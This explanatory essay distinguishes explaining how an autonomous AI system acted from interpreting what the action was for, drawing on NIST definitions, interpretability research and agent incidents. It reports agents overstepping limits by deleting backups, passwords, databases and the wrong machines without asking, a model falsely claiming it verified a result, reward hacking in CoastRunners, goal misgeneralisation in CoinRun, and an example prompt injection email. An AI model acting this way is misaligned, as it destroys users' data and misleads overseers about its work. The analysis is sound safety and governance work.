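# Explaining What an Autonomous System Did and Interpreting What It Was Meant to Do

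## Autonomous systems and the questions asked about their actions

An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects and carries out actions without a person approving each one. A driverless car is a familiar example. The passenger names a destination, and software then reads cameras and other sensors, estimates where nearby cars and pedestrians will go next, picks a path, and controls the steering and brakes. If the car brakes hard on a clear road, its stored data may show exactly when and how hard it braked. Why it braked is a separate question. The car may have been avoiding a plastic bag that its software had classed as a child, or making room for an ambulance, and the right response depends on the reason.

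An AI agent is an autonomous system built on a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. It plans, uses software tools and acts over many steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey written by more than 100 independent experts, describes agents as systems that pursue goals that users often set in ordinary language. Programmers now routinely let agents edit and delete files on their machines.

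### Networks, training and rewards

Driverless cars and AI agents both rely on neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation made of small, similar steps called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a stored number called a weight, adds up the results and passes on the total. In a common design, the neuron passes on zero if the total is negative. A large network has billions of weights.

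A training program, rather than an engineer, normally sets a network's weights. It feeds the network examples, measures the error in its output, and adjusts the weights to reduce that error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that in a network that processes images, the early layers might come to detect edges and the later ones faces, though no engineer wrote a rule for either. A language model is a network trained on a very large amount of text to predict how a passage continues.

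Developers often follow this with a stage of training that uses a reward, a number that scores the network's output. The training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The reward is only a proxy for what the developer wants, so the network can score well by doing something the developer doesn't want. For example, a reward for lower disk usage gives the same credit for deleting the accounts as for deleting junk.

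Engineers turn a language model into an agent by wrapping it in ordinary software. The model produces text that contains a command, and the software runs the command and returns the result to the model, which continues from there. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) lists the parts around the model as perception, memory, tools and a repeating loop of action and feedback. Since every command passes through the surrounding software, which can store it, a complete log of what an agent did is quite feasible.

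The network itself is harder to read. A developer can open the file of weights and look at any number in it without learning what the numbers jointly compute. Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* gives a vivid case. The trading firm published an entire network, weights included, and invited the public to work out what it did. For almost every input the output was 0. A university student named Alex began with the last two layers, where he found this pattern:

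r(v − x − 1) − 2r(v − x) + r(v − x + 1)

Here v is a whole number from earlier layers, x is a fixed number stored in the network, and r turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. When v equals x, the three terms are 0, 0 and 1, which sum to 1. When v is 5 more than x, they are 4, −10 and 6, which sum to 0, and any v below x also gives 0. So the pattern tests whether v equals x. The weights 1, −2 and 1 have no label explaining this, so Alex had to work it out.

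That was a handful of weights, but the rest of the network had about two million nodes. Alex spent many days merging redundant nodes and running automated solvers on the remainder, without success. He made progress when he asked what a puzzle-setter would plausibly have built. It was probably a function that is hard to run backwards, which suggested a hash. A hash turns text into a short scrambled fingerprint. The layer widths also repeated in 32 identical blocks, as the steps of a hash function might. He compared the network's internal values with the output of several common hashes, and MD5 matched.

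Alex had an advantage over people who study trained networks because a person had designed this network by hand, so its workings had a clear explanation. Training doesn't guarantee that a network will have one, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes the inner workings of AI models as poorly understood.

### An agent deletes the backups

In an invented case, a firm is short of disk space, and an employee tells an AI agent to free storage by removing files nobody uses. The agent lists folders by size, checks when anyone last opened them, deletes the firm's only backups, which take up 40 GB, and reports that the space is free. The log shows every command, so nobody disputes what happened on the disk.

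Ordinary requests like this sometimes go wrong. In the forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, one user reports that they asked OpenAI's coding agent to delete unnecessary files from a project folder and lost 700 GB from across the drive.

At least three readings fit the log in the invented case. One is that the instruction as worded covered the backups. Nobody had opened them in months, which is normal for backups, so nobody was using them in the literal sense. On this reading, the agent did as it was told, and the remedy is a better instruction that names the folders the agent may delete or says that backups must be kept.

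Experiments support the idea that wording matters this much. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked four coding agents to tidy a folder that held two project documents, two pieces of trash and the only copy of a set of production passwords. Three of the four deleted the passwords. They also ran paired scenarios on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with prompts that differed only in whether they included a passage stating what the agent was allowed to touch. Claude Code overstepped 17.1% of the time without the passage and never with it.

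The person who wrote the prompt is not necessarily at fault. Qu and colleagues count these deletions as cases where the agent failed to infer a limit that the context made clear, and most people would ask before deleting the only copy of a password file. Careful wording does not always help, either. In the safety document for its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI describes a user who authorised the deletion of three named virtual machines. The agent could not find those names, so it picked three other machines and wiped them without asking. OpenAI attributes such behaviour to both overeagerness and a habit of assuming that anything the user has not clearly prohibited is allowed.

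Another possibility is that the agent wrongly believed the backups were spare copies of something the firm kept elsewhere. "Believed" here means that the agent's calculations treated the backups as duplicates and that this led to the deletion. Adding the instruction "never delete our only backups" would do little good, because the agent could try to follow it and still delete these. The agent needs better information and a check before it acts, such as clear labels on the backups or a rule that it must locate the second copy before deleting the first.

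Mistakes like this are well documented. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that in September 2026 an agent was clearing out a test folder that contained junctions, which look like folders but point to files stored somewhere else. The agent followed them and deleted about 48,000 live files in under two minutes. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had told the agent to leave his original working files alone, so loose wording is a poor explanation for the deletion. Confusion about the junctions explains exactly which files the agent deleted.

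There is less evidence in the case of PocketOS, a company that supplies software to car rental firms. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that a coding agent wiped the company's live database and the attached backups in about nine seconds. The agent had been working in staging, a rehearsal copy of the service. When the founder confronted it, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It gave this explanation after the event and under accusation, and the explanation may or may not match what produced the command. Railway, the company that hosted the data, recovered it and changed its system so that deletions of this type take effect after a delay, which gives somebody time to notice a mistake.

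Finally, the agent may have been trying to reduce disk usage regardless of what was lost, because training had rewarded it for freeing space. In that case, it deleted the backups because they were large, and the phrase about files nobody uses had little to do with the choice. Telling the agent that no other copy exists would not change its behavior, because it never considered whether other copies existed. Forbidding it to touch backups would protect them, but it could still delete the next large folder that nobody had thought to mention. The developer would have to change what training rewards or withdraw the model.

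The accounts of the real deletions above do not suggest anything so single-minded. A closer parallel is another episode that OpenAI reports, in which GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that wiped the wrong machines, stated in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation. In fact, the script had been given the expected answer, so the model met the visible target without doing the work. OpenAI only suspects that the model's greater persistence is part of the cause. Changes to training appear to affect such behaviour. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that its later GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, after changes ranging from the initial training data to the grading used in reinforcement learning, the reward stage of training.

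The readings matter even if a confirmation step would have saved the backups under any of them. Asking for confirmation does seem to help. In the tests by Qu and colleagues, the one product that stops to ask before continuing overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model inside it, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for the three more permissive products, though other differences between the products may explain part of the gap. But a confirmation step limits the harm from a fault without repairing it. It also removes some of the autonomy that made the agent worth using, and a firm that wants to know when it can safely drop the step still needs the right reading.

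### The people who ask

Under each of the three readings, the fault also lies with different people: whoever wrote the instruction, whoever set up the files and the checks, or whoever trained the model. Several parties have reason to care which reading is correct, and each has a different decision to make.

- The operator, the person or firm that put the agent to work, must decide whether to keep it running and what to change first: the instruction, the agent's permissions or the product. This decision usually cannot wait for a full inquiry.
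- An affected person has lost something through an agent that somebody else chose to use. In the PocketOS case these were the rental firms whose bookings disappeared. They must decide whether to accept the operator's account, seek compensation or take their business elsewhere.
- An investigator must decide which causes the evidence supports and what would prevent a repeat. Investigators tend to have more time and access than the others, and they can leave a cause open if the evidence runs out.
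- A regulator has to think about agents that have not failed yet. One employee's careless sentence calls for no action against the product, whereas a fault in training is present in every copy of the model and may justify a restriction or a recall. Reports from many users help to tell these apart, and registers such as the OECD's incident monitor collect them; OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) is one entry.
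- A court must decide who answers for the loss, and it has to reach a judgment even when the evidence about the agent stays incomplete.

All five could agree on every line of the log of the deleted backups and still be unable to decide. They would know that the agent removed 40 GB and which commands it used. With access to the network, they might even learn how its calculations led to those commands, but they would still have to establish what the deletion was meant to achieve.

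Public statements about such incidents often fail to separate what the system did from what it was meant to do. In July 2026 Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI described a group of deletions by GPT-5.6, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. He said the model had tried to redefine a setting that normally holds the location of the user's home folder, in order to create a temporary directory, and had then deleted the home folder. Sottiaux called this "an honest mistake". His account of the setting explains how the files were deleted, but "honest" is a claim about what the model was trying to do, and it needs separate evidence. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* lists OpenAI's response as revised documentation, safer permission modes and extra safeguards. That response depends on the claim because it treats the deletions as a mistake.

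Alex ran into the same difficulty with the Jane Street puzzle. He noticed that the network gave wrong MD5 values for inputs longer than 32 characters, and he traced the error to a circuit in the first seven layers that stores the input's length. He then knew what the network did with long inputs and how, but not whether the designers had planted the flaw as a way into the puzzle. He spent about two days pursuing that possibility before he wrote to the designers and learned that the flaw was an accident, which further work on the weights could not have shown.

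People who govern an autonomous system therefore have two questions to ask about anything it does. The first is what it did and how, and the answer is an explanation. The second is what the action was for, and the answer is an interpretation, whether the purpose is the designer's, the user's or the system's own.

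## How explanation and interpretation are defined

Researchers often use "explain" and "interpret" as synonyms, and those who separate the two words disagree about which belongs to which question. One convention, based on work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, uses "explanation" for how a system worked and "interpretation" for what its behaviour was for. In *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a NIST report, Broniatowski (2021) argued that explainability and interpretability are distinct requirements for a machine-learning system. Laws had begun to require accounts of automated decisions, and he wanted definitions precise enough for engineers to build standards on.

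He defines an explanation as a description of the process that led to an output, which people should check against the implementation, meaning the data, code and stored numbers that make the system work. An interpretation gives the output a meaning that somebody can act on, and people should check it against the system's functional purpose, the job it is there to do.

A car's check-engine light is his shortest example. The explanation for the light might be that the car's software detected an irregular flow of fuel. The interpretation, for the driver, is that a mechanic should look at the car. Most drivers can act on the interpretation without the explanation. The mechanic needs more information, because the light also comes on when the engine is fine but the sensor has an electrical fault, and so plugs in a tool that reads a diagnostic code. If the sensor is at fault, a driver who blamed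 the engine was wrong about what caused the light but still right to visit the mechanic.

A purpose also provides a standard for judging success. Broniatowski describes a program that sorts job applicants by merit before interviews. Its explanation for rejecting someone might be that the person's combined qualifications fell short of those of borderline candidates in the training data. That explanation can be entirely correct even if the program is bad, for example because it sorts people by age or race. Recognizing this as a failure requires knowing the purpose of the interviews.

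### A recommendation against antibiotics

His medical example shows how little the two accounts of a single output may have in common. A patient has an infection of the nose or throat, and a program advises the physician whether to prescribe antibiotics, which work only on bacteria. The program uses logistic regression, a formula that turns a weighted sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

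Here p is the probability that the illness is bacterial. Each x is 1 if the patient has a particular symptom and 0 otherwise, and each b is a coefficient, a weight set by training. Broniatowski gives no coefficients, so suppose that b₀ is −3.0, a sore throat adds 0.6, a fever adds 0.7 and a cough subtracts 0.9. A patient with only those three symptoms has a z of −2.6, which makes p about 0.07. That is within the 5% to 10% range in his example, and the program recommends neither antibiotics nor further tests. The explanation consists only of the coefficients, the patient's symptoms and this arithmetic.

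The interpretation of the same recommendation is that antibiotics would almost certainly not help this patient, that they could cause uncomfortable side effects, and that needless prescriptions harm other people by encouraging resistant bacteria. Each point connects a rough category of risk to something physicians and patients care about, and a physician could repeat all three to the patient.

However, the formula does not include resistance. The program computed a probability from symptoms and did not estimate harm to other people. Whoever chose the cut-off for prescribing may have considered resistance, but the coefficients do not record that reasoning. The interpretation therefore gives good reasons to accept the recommendation but does not describe what happened inside the program.

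The interpretation can also change while the explanation stays the same. A physician may know that the patient is unusually vulnerable to bacterial infection, or may prefer to be safe. The probability is still 7%, but the physician now sees it as a reason to prescribe.

The boundary is less clear in a second example, a program that recommends rejecting someone who has applied to rent a home. The interpretation is that the applicant looks risky because they lack a rental history, and that they should build one. The explanation is again a set of coefficients and a probability, which in this case fell below the threshold for acceptance. Broniatowski notes that an analyst with the equation might see that rental history contributed most to the result, so both accounts can lead to the same fact. The advice to the applicant also assumes that the lack of a rental history caused the rejection. If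 the score had depended on the applicant's current address instead, building a rental history would not help. Unlike the driver, who did not need to be right about the engine, an applicant who wants a different result next time needs a correct account of what determined the score.

### Evidence from psychology

Broniatowski draws mainly on fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological theory of memory and judgement, for support. According to the theory, people store the same information in several forms at once. A verbatim representation keeps the detail, such as a 6.1342% chance of rain, while a gist representation keeps the simple meaning, such as "essentially no chance of rain". People tend to decide using the least precise form that still separates their options, and the gist is usually enough to decide whether to go to the beach.

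Forming a gist requires knowledge beyond the figures themselves, so it is more than rounding a number. In one of his illustrations, several programs sort online accounts into malicious and harmless ones. One program is right 52.4% of the time and another 26.7%. A novice would choose the first. A computer scientist who knows that the two kinds of account are equally common would see that the first is barely better than a coin toss, while swapping the second's labels would make it right 73.3% of the time.

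The theory matters for the definitions because people form representations of gist and detail in parallel and do not derive the gist from the detail. If this also applies to AI, adding detail to an explanation will not make it an interpretation, and designers have to provide each separately. Experts rely on gist more than novices do in their own fields, which suggests that relying on gist is not just a shortcut for people who cannot follow the detail.

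The step from memory to AI is weaker than it looks, though, because evidence that people store a number and its gist separately does not show that they treat mechanism and purpose separately. The 6.1342% and the "no chance of rain" are two ways of remembering one output, while an explanation in Broniatowski's sense describes how the output came about. He grants that explanations are only closer to verbatim representations than interpretations are. Construal level theory, which he also cites, is more relevant. Psychologists who use it distinguish concrete thinking about how something happens from more abstract thinking about why, and he reports experiments in which the more abstract kind led to better decisions.

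Little of this research involved AI output. The participants mostly read stories, judged medical risks, chose between gambles or awarded damages. As of 2021, Broniatowski could cite a few experiments with machine-learning systems, and he called the data behind his central distinction preliminary. In one experiment, people got better at retrieving the correct number when the AI system was more accurate, but not when they used a leading explanation tool. In another, people who saw a simple model with few inputs predicted no better than others, and the extra information may have made them worse at correcting the model's errors.

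These results are evidence against the assumption that people decide better once they can see the mechanism. But as he describes them, neither experiment compared an explanation with an interpretation of the same output, so they do not show that interpretations would have done better. He also cites research in which displays that conveyed the gist increased people's trust, confidence and understanding, though more trust is good only when the output is trustworthy. In their overview *Artificial intelligence explainability*, McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) warn that accounts of a system's behaviour create unjustified trust when they look more rigorous and complete than they are.

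### Levels of how and why

The engineering support comes from Jens Rasmussen, who studied how technical experts, largely electrical engineers, reason about complex systems such as nuclear power plants. He arranged their descriptions of a system in a hierarchy that runs from its physical form at the bottom to its functional purpose at the top. Broniatowski applies the hierarchy to a program that recommends loans:

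- Functional purpose: recommending loans
- Abstract function: determining a credit score
- General function: running a neural network
- Physical function: carrying out the computation
- Physical form: the workstation and its storage units

Each level carries out the one above it. An engineer moves down the list to find out how something happens and up to find out why it is there. Rasmussen and Lind noted that engineers switch between levels as they diagnose a fault.

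Whether something answers "how" or "why" therefore depends on the level one starts from. The neural network is why the computation below it is run, and it is also how the credit score above it is produced. Similarly, the agent that deleted a firm's only backups did so to free storage, which the firm wanted so that its work could continue. The deletion freed storage but put that work at risk. "What was it for?" has a different answer at each level, so anyone giving an interpretation needs to state which level it concerns.

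Rasmussen's levels suit a power plant because engineers gave every pump and valve a function. Training does not assign functions to the parts of a network in this way. People can state the purpose of the whole loan program and list the hardware it runs on, yet the network in between may have no part with a function anyone would recognise. The hierarchy is a good way to organise questions about a trained system, but the questions at some levels may have no answer.

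### NIST's definitions

NIST uses the distinction in its AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance released in January 2023. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the framework's section on what makes AI trustworthy, defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" and interpretability as the "meaning of AI systems' output in the context of their designed functional purposes". The section cites Broniatowski's report for more detail.

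Under the framework, transparency can answer "what happened", explainability can answer "how" the system made a decision, and interpretability can answer "why" it made the decision "and its meaning or context to the user". For the deleted backups, the log shows what happened and an account of the agent's calculations shows how it made the decision, so an explanation covers the first two questions.

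There is some reason to distinguish transparency from explanation, since NIST treats transparency as a matter of who can access the information. A firm that keeps a perfect log of what happened but shows it to nobody offers its customers no transparency. Even a log that everybody can read may leave out how the system reached its decision.

These definitions may change. NIST's web page for the guidance, *AI Risk Management Framework*, carries a notice that version 1.0 is under revision. NIST added a companion document on generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note for another on critical infrastructure in April 2026. As of early December 2026 it had not released a revised framework, so the 2023 wording stands. NIST's general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), still listed the framework under its original name after an edit on 30 September 2026.

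### Rival uses of the same words

Outside NIST, "explanation" and "interpretation" have no settled meaning. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares definitions from several groups of software researchers and concludes that no universally applicable one exists yet.

One of the most widely quoted definitions of interpretability, from Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim in 2017, is "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". This definition makes explaining part of interpretability and leaves open whether the person learns about a mechanism or a purpose.

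Broniatowski quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin as saying that an interpretable model has a form that is useful to someone or that respects what experts know about the subject, such as a rule that more of one thing never leads to less of another. Explainability, by contrast, involves building a second model afterwards to explain a first one that nobody can read. Rudin recommends interpretable models for high-stakes decisions because the second model can misrepresent the first. She would probably consider the antibiotic formula interpretable, since a data scientist can read it directly, whereas NIST would call its coefficients an explanation.

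Rhys Ward wrote *Interpretability techniques* as guidance for a University of York programme that studies how to show that autonomous systems are safe. It uses "interpretability" as an umbrella term for transparency and explainability. In Ward's terms, a system is transparent if people understand how it works and explainable if they understand why it makes its decisions, whereas NIST associates explainability with "how". Ward also summarises a paper by Zachary Lipton, who found that writers were using "interpretability" for several distinct ideas. Lipton separated models that are simple enough to understand from methods that try to explain a model after training.

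McDermid and colleagues, also at York, nearly reverse NIST's terms. They connect interpretability with some understanding of how a model generates a prediction, and collectively call the techniques that provide this understanding "explainability methods".

The name of mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal computations of neural networks, adds to the confusion. Most of the field's findings describe how a network computes something, which NIST calls explanation. For example, the student Alex worked out that a pattern of weights tested whether two numbers were equal.

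| Who uses the words | Question for "explainable" | Question for "interpretable" |
|---|---|---|
| Broniatowski; NIST | How did the system produce this output? | What does the output mean, given the system's purpose? |
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | Part of interpretability | Can a person understand it? |
| Rudin | How does a second model approximate the first? | How does the model itself work? |
| Lipton | No separate question | Several, including how a model works |
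| Ward | Why did it decide this, meaning which factors mattered? | Both how it works and why it decides |
| McDermid and colleagues | Collective name for the methods | How did the model generate this prediction? |
| Leue and colleagues | What would help this person understand the system? | What does it mean, in terms a person understands? |
| Mechanistic interpretability | No fixed use | How do the network's internal computations work? |

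The disagreement with Ward is smaller than the wording makes it seem. The methods he lists under explainability identify the inputs that mattered to a decision or build a simpler approximation of the model. Both describe the mechanism, so NIST would classify them as "how". Most of the rival definitions are about mechanism and differ mainly over how direct or readable the account must be. Someone who buys a product because it is "interpretable" may get a readable formula and learn nothing about purpose, so a contract or standard should state the question that must be answered.

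### Whether the distinction depends on the user

Broniatowski insists that designers ask for whom a system is explainable or interpretable, because people differ in mathematical skill, knowledge of the subject and how much detail they want. He cites a finding that users with a background in computer science were more likely to agree that a system was useful and trustworthy if they understood how it worked. He also expects explanation and interpretation to be nearly the same for some developers, who can infer a design's consequences from its details.

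Leue and colleagues define an explanation as information that contributes to a person's understanding of some matter, where the person represents a target group and the explanation has a context and a goal. Their running example is a smart coffee machine, with customers, maintenance workers and software developers as possible target groups. A fault code could be an explanation for a maintenance worker but not for a customer. The matter to be understood can be a system's behaviour, reasoning or intention, so an account of the system's purpose would also be an explanation. Interpretation would then be one kind of explanation rather than its counterpart.

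Whether a user understands an account is separate from whether the account is correct. A fault code is right or wrong about the machine no matter who reads it, and a clear account of the wrong mechanism is a bad explanation for every reader. Leue and colleagues propose adding correctness to their definition for much the same reason. The user's skill affects how a developer should present an explanation, but not whether it is true. If everything depended on the user, the distinction between explanation and interpretation would be hard to enforce, because an auditor would have to ask who had read an account before calling it an explanation.

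Interpretations depend on people more than explanations do. Broniatowski relates an interpretation both to the system's designed purpose and to its users' goals, values and preferences, and these can differ. To the landlord, a low score means that the applicant may not pay the rent, while to the applicant it means another month of searching and perhaps a record to build or correct. Both readings suit the people who hold them, and studying the coefficients could not establish either as the right one for everyone. An interpretation can still be right or wrong, but only once it is clear whose purpose it refers to.

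### Cause, purpose and justification

NIST pairs interpretability with "why", which is less useful than it could be because that word has more than one meaning. Asked why the agent deleted the backups, an engineer might answer that the folder came near the top of a list sorted by size, which is a cause. The employee might answer that the agent was trying to free storage, which is a purpose. Both answers are ordinary English, and they are compatible.

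The definitions do not consistently separate explanation from interpretation. Broniatowski reserves "why" for interpretation, yet his example of a good explanation is that an algorithm leans towards refusing visas because its training data are unbalanced. Most people would call that a reason why. NIST suggests that developers can often address risks to interpretability by describing why a system made a particular prediction. A developer could follow that advice by listing the most influential inputs, but this would only be another explanation, not an interpretation.

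Someone who asks "why" may also want a justification. McDermid and colleagues point out that philosophers expect some explanations to give good reasons for a belief or an action, ones that would justify it to those it affects. They argue that current explanation methods do not supply such reasons. A method may show that a model gives a feature a large weight, which the model does because the feature produced accurate results in training. The people who chose the data and the measure of success have to answer for whether that was an acceptable basis for the decision.

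An action's purpose and its justification can easily differ. The aim of freeing storage explains the deletion but doesn't excuse it. The harm from resistant bacteria justifies withholding antibiotics, even though preventing that harm was not the program's aim. People who ask only "why?" may mistake one kind of answer for another. It would be better to ask what caused the action, what it was meant to achieve, and whether that was a good enough reason.

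### From meaning to intended purpose

In NIST's definition, "meaning" is what an output signifies given the system's designed purpose, not what the system was intended to do. NIST treats that purpose as known, but an incident investigator often has to establish what the purpose was, and the purpose at issue may not be the designer's.

The firm can interpret the deletion of its backups correctly without knowing why the agent deleted them. To the firm, the deletion means that it has nothing to restore from if a disk fails and should make a new copy today. This interpretation is sound in NIST's sense because it follows from what backups are for and the firm can act on it at once. But it is equally true whether the agent followed a badly worded instruction, mistook the backups for spare copies or cared only about reducing disk usage, so it does not help the firm determine which of these is the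 reason.

The mismatch is understandable, because Broniatowski was writing mainly about systems that produce output, such as a forecast, a score or a warning light, for a person to read before deciding what to do. That person mainly needs to know what to make of the output. An autonomous system acts without waiting for a reader, so the deletion has already happened by the time anyone considers what it means. Those in charge also want to know what the deletion was supposed to accomplish.

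Inferring intended purpose from meaning requires additional evidence, some of which must establish the purpose independently of the action under review. If investigators inferred the purpose from the result, they would treat every accident as deliberate and conclude, for example, that an agent that wiped the wrong machines had wanted to wipe them. Design documents and the wording of the request are better starting points. Investigators must then specify whether the purpose they describe is the designer's, the user's or the system's own.

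Evidence must also connect the purpose to the action. The developer's documents may show that the agent was meant to follow instructions and protect data, and the employee's message may show that the employee wanted unused files removed, but neither shows why the agent chose the backup folder. To find out, an investigator could repeat the task on a test system with the backups clearly labelled as the only copy. If the agent then left them alone, that would suggest it had mistaken them for duplicates. If it deleted them anyway, the investigator would have to look more closely at the instruction and at what training had rewarded.

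## The designer's purpose, the user's instruction and the system's own goal

When people complain that an autonomous system did something it was "not intended" to do, they can mean three things. The system may have departed from its designed purpose, which is what the developer built and documented it to do. It may have departed from the instruction the user gave it on that occasion. Or the result may not have been part of the system's own goal, which is the outcome its choices work towards, whether or not anybody wants it.

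The designer's purpose, the user's instruction and the system's own goal usually coincide. When a driverless car takes a passenger to the station, it does what its maker built it to do, follows the passenger's instruction and, as far as anyone can tell from its driving, has the goal of reaching the station. But the three can differ, and the evidence for each comes from a different source.

To establish the designed purpose, investigators can read what the developer wrote before the event: requirements, test plans, the code that computes the reward and, for language models, published specifications of behaviour. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, describes a "chain of command" in which some instructions outrank others. The European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, calls for a comparable document. According to *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and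 Singh, 2026), providers of the most advanced models should, under the code, write a "model specification" that sets out the principles the model should follow, their order of priority, the topics it should refuse and its system prompt (the standing instructions that apply across conversations). Such documents show what the developer wanted, or wanted readers to believe it wanted, but not whether training achieved it.

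Evidence of the instruction is in the prompts and any accompanying mandate, such as a spending limit or a list of folders the agent may open. The software around the model can store all of this word for word, but several people may have written it. Neumann and colleagues describe a "prompt stack" in which the model's provider sets base rules, a firm that builds a product on the model adds its own, and the user types last, often without seeing the rest. The firm's system prompt is an instruction to the model from the firm's point of view, but part of the product's design from its customers' point of view. Investigators therefore need to know who wrote each line as well as what it contains.

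Nobody writes down the system's own goal. The reward shows only what training encouraged, and the system may have learned a different goal. Evidence of that goal comes from how the system behaves when circumstances change and from its internal computations, and obtaining either kind usually takes an experiment.

### What the text of an instruction can show

Instruction text is the easiest of these sources to collect and read, and some government policies use it. In the United States, companies that sell language models to federal agencies may disclose a system prompt as evidence that a model is ideologically neutral. Neumann and colleagues identified two assumptions behind such policies: that readers can infer intent from an instruction's text, and that they can predict the system's behaviour from it. They concluded that neither assumption reliably holds.

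Their evidence is a review of 287 papers from 2022 to 2025. They extracted each paper's distinct claims about what system-level instructions are for or what they achieve, then sorted the claims under eight goals, such as alignment, stability and security. The claims conflicted under every goal. Some researchers found that stating values explicitly made unsafe outputs rarer. Others found that models broke constraints despite direct instructions, stopped following instructions in long conversations, or followed a lower-ranked instruction more reliably than a higher-ranked one.

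The case against predicting behaviour from text is the better supported of the two, but the review behind it collects claims without pooling measured effects or tracking how the claims changed over time. The review cannot show whether the models of late 2026 follow system prompts better than those of 2022 did. It also does not show that instructions have little effect. Qu and colleagues added a passage on permissions to Claude Code's prompts, and it made a clear difference, but they had to run the agent to find that out.

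The case against inferring intent rests more on argument. People read an instruction with a shared sense of obligation and context, and a model may process the same instruction quite differently. Developers sometimes generate prompts with software, and these can look unlike anything a person would write. Providers revise prompts at short notice, so a disclosed copy may be out of date. A vendor that expects an inspection can also write a prompt to look compliant. Neumann and colleagues call the result a "compliance illusion".

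A stored prompt is good evidence of what its author asked for, provided the investigator has the version that was in use at the time. It is weaker evidence of what the author wanted, and weaker still of what the system pursued.

### Cases in which the three come apart

The following table gives the usual pattern in five kinds of failure.

| Failure | What agrees | What diverges |
|---|---|---|
| A component breaks | Designed purpose, instruction and system's goal | Only the outcome |
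| The reward is badly specified | The system's goal and the reward as written | The designed purpose |
| The goal generalises wrongly | The designed purpose and the reward or instruction | The system's goal |
| An outsider hijacks the instruction | The designed purpose and the user's instruction | The instruction the system acts on |
| The user misuses the system | The instruction and, if the system complies, its goal | The designed purpose |

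Suppose a driverless car is approaching a red light when a brake line bursts, and the car rolls into the junction. The maker built the car to stop, the passenger wanted it to stop, and the software ordered it to stop, so the burst brake line explains nearly everything anyone needs to know. A faulty camera is less clear-cut. If the software registers the red light as green, the car drives on deliberately, but its goal is still to arrive safely and the mistake is factual.

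Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar distinction for trained agents. They count it as a capability failure when an agent gets stuck or dies, and as a goal failure when it moves skilfully to the wrong place. They consider goal failures potentially more dangerous because a capable agent can use its skill to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas incompetence causes only accidents. But a car accident can kill, so the comparison is little help in judging which failure is more dangerous in a particular product.

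A well-known example of a badly specified reward comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that OpenAI researchers trained an agent to maximise the score, assuming that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players without having to finish the course.

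As DeepMind (2020) explains, the points for targets changed the best strategy from finishing the race to going in circles. If the boat had instead been rewarded for progress, and had lost as much for going backwards as it gained for going forwards, a full circle would have earned it a net reward of zero. No user gave the boat an instruction, so the difference here is between what the developers wanted and the reward they wrote. An investigator who had only the reward code would conclude that the boat worked as designed.

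In another video game, CoinRun, the reward was right but the agent still learned the wrong goal. The player starts at the left of each level and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far end, then moved the coin. The agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. Langosco and colleagues call the goal they rewarded the "intended objective" and the goal the agent appeared to pursue the "behavioral objective". Nobody could have told the two apart during training, because reaching the end always meant reaching the coin.

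The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the boat's kind of failure goal misspecification and the CoinRun agent's kind goal misgeneralisation. They need different repairs. The boat needed a new reward, whereas in CoinRun placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results without a change to the reward. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines, across over 100 training pipelines, whether knowing how developers trained an agent is enough to predict its goal in unfamiliar settings.

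Even speaking of "the system's goal" in the singular may be too simple. The CoinRun agents might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level instead of simply moving right, and Langosco and colleagues had to run further experiments to favour the second explanation. They also found that the part of the network that chooses moves had learned a different stand-in for the coin from the part that estimates future reward.

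*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found a related weakness in a language-model agent that was given a goal in a prompt and placed on a small grid. When the agent needed a key to open a door on the way, it collected the key and reached the goal every time. But objects that looked like goals and had no use in the task also influenced its movements. The paper suggests that associations from training, such as the link between keys and progress in games, may have competed with the prompt. If so, the agent mostly followed a clear instruction, but its training also affected its choices.

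An outsider can also supply the instruction. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants text in material that the agent will read, and the model treats it as an order. Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarise the week's emails from suppliers, and one email contains a line telling it to forward the customer list. If the agent forwards the list, it goes against both its designed purpose and the employee's instruction. Its goal may not have changed, however, if training gave it a general tendency to follow instructions. The fix would be to help the model distinguish orders from the material it reads, or to restrict what it can send. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) therefore separates prompt injection from problems with the system's own goal, and notes that AgentDojo, a test environment for such attacks, addresses the narrower question of whether injected text changes what an agent does.

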